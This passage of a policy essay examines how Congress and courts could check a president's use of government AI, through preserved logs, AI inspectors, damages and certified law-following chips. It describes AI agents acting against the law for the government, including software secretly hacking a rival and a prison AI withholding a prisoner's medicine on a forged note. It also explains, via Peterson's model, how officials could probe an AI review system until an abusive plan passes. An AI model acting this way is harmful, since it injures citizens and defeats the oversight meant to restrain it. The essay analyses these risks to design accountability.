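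Rozenshtein himself doubts that expertise would be enough, since members of Congress may understand an AI system well and still defer to the president. Better tools might help Congress draft a bill in an afternoon, but they wouldn't give members of the president's party a reason to vote for it.

### Records, inspectors and damages

The judge in the humanities grants case learned about the use of ChatGPT only after she ordered the government to produce more documents. Preserved logs would make disclosure depend less on a persistent judge or a brave official. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could forbid spending on a president's AI system unless the system keeps its prompts, outputs and logs. Logs could also show which office was responsible for an act, which matters because O'Keefe and colleagues worry that government software might hack a rival politician without revealing that it belonged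 to the government.

A log protects people only if someone can read it in time. DiNapoli thinks the Presidential Records Act would cover some of these records, but that law generally keeps a president's records closed to the public until at least five years after the president leaves office. Records released that late wouldn't help a student who had lost a visa and gone home years earlier. DiNapoli also expects disputes over executive privilege, a president's claim to keep advice confidential.

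Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could read the logs sooner. Rozenshtein proposes an independent one for AI, with technical experts and permission to see classified systems. Such an inspector could look for the selective prosecution described earlier, in which software finds minor violations by three million people and the government prosecutes 1,000 of them. If 500 of the violators were prominent critics and the government chose at random, it would be expected to prosecute:

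500 × 1,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = about 0.17 critics

Even five critics among the 1,000 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The government might have another explanation, such as more serious violations, but it would have to give one. The inspector could make this comparison only if the logs also covered the people the government had left alone.

Rozenshtein worries that agencies might capture their inspectors, but dismissal is a more immediate danger. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. *Slaughter* makes it harder still to argue that Congress can protect an inspector inside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office is safer because it works for Congress and the president can't dismiss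 its head, though it depends on agencies to hand over their records.

Damages could partly replace the lost limits by making each wrongful action cost the government money. At $10,000 each, 10,000 wrongful cancellations would cost $100 million. But a permanent Treasury fund usually pays judgments against the United States, so the president and the agency would bear little of that cost. Congress could take the money from the agency's own budget instead, though that might leave the agency with fewer staff to correct its mistakes.

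AI may also remove the right to sue. In an example from *Law-Following AI*, a prison warden takes offence at something a prisoner said and forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold the prisoner's medicine. This permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Even in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay on the warden's behalf. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a legal person, the state is immune, and the medical staff believed the note.

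O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people harmed by the federal government's AI henchmen sue the government directly, without the usual immunities. They also suggest that courts could set aside regulatory orders issued by such agents. Setting aside an order might protect people better than damages would, since a court could act before the order did much harm. People also would not have to prove how much they had lost.

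### A government that inherits the checks

The people these checks are meant to restrain can study them. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) argues that the work of making government AI accountable can help a later government abuse it.

AI systems give uncertain answers, so an agency can't simply act on them. It has to add tests, thresholds and standard forms of justification that sort each proposed action into "pass" or "flag" consistently enough to defend in court. Peterson calls the boundary between the two the alignment surface. A later leader who wants to use a regulator against political opponents could submit a plan to the system, see what it flags, and revise the plan until it passes. In an older bureaucracy, that leader would have had to persuade many officials to twist the rules in the same way, and any of them might have refused or disclosed the plan.

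In Peterson's model, the chance that a hostile government finds at least one damaging plan that works is:

1 − (1 − ρψ)^(M × N)

Here ρ is the chance that a single attempt passes review and could do serious damage, ψ is the chance that a plan that passes stays in force long enough to matter, M is the number of attempts at each decision point, and N is the number of decision points. The table uses invented numbers, with ρ at 1 per cent and N at 20, to show how quickly small chances add up.

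| | Attempts at each point (M) | Chance a plan stays in force (ψ) | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50 | 20% | 86% |
| Limit on attempts | 10 | 20% | 33% |
| Faster courts | 50 | 5% | 39% |
| Both | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Peterson also recommends separating the people who review plans from the people who carry them out, which would make it harder to turn the reviewers' reactions into a plan that works.

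In this model, clearer procedures make open lawbreaking easier to catch, but they also make it easier to learn what will pass review. Suppose moderate standardisation cuts the chance of successful open abuse from 40 to 20 per cent, and further standardisation cuts it only to 15. The chance of successful abuse that passes review rises from 5 to 17 and then to 28 per cent. The chance that at least one kind succeeds then falls from 43 to 34 per cent, before rising again to 39. In this example, further standardisation is still safer than none, but the moderate level is safest.

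Peterson presents no data, and the result depends on how much room the law leaves for argument. Precise rules can leave a hostile government fewer ambiguities to exploit, and Peterson accepts that this could cancel the effect. The danger should also be smaller where AI only advises officials. People already game human reviewers, as agencies do when they split a large rule into small ones to avoid White House review. The model is most useful for adding to the case for logs. Peterson distinguishes records that help outsiders see what happened from standardisation that helps insiders learn what will pass, and finds only the standardisation harmful.

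One remedy is to have the logs include every rejected version of a plan, so that a court reviewing the fiftieth version could read the other 49. An aide who had first asked the system to investigate "the president's critics" would find it hard to claim that the final wording about charities' late tax filings was innocent. Aides would respond by trying out their wording on a private copy of the model, so the agency would also have to restrict who could have one.

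### How rules and obstacles fail

Practical obstacles, while they last, are probably harder to evade than written rules. A legal opinion can't shorten a search that takes 50,000 hours of work. But a government can get around a written rule by interpreting it narrowly, by finding a route it doesn't cover, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did when it bought location data, or by dismissing the person who enforces it.

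But practical obstacles can disappear without a vote. Australia's Parliament never decided that officials should be able to pursue 20,000 people a week. The department removed the old limit when it automated its checks. Removing a legal protection usually takes a vote, a court ruling or an open breach, which opponents can see and argue against. *Slaughter* is a partial exception because the justices ended a protection that Congress had never repealed, though they still had to give their reasons in public and answer a dissent. Rules can also fail without anyone noticing, as when an agency keeps every log but nobody reads them.

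Lawmakers can sometimes back a legal rule with a technical barrier. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could design AI chips to run only agents that an outside body had certified as law-following, and that Congress could require the government to use those chips. A White House that wanted to use an agent willing to break the law would then need different hardware as well as a legal opinion approving it. The strength of this barrier would depend heavily on who controlled certification, since a president who could appoint and dismiss the certifiers could get such an agent certified.

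The timing of legal protections may matter as much as their design. Peterson points out that AI can quickly expand what a government does, while the protections need statutes, independent staff and money, and often arrive only after a scandal. By then a president has the new capacity and can veto limits on it. Congress would have more leverage earlier, when the executive still needs money to build the system. It could fund the system only if inspectors' access to the logs and people's right to challenge the system's decisions in court were already in place.
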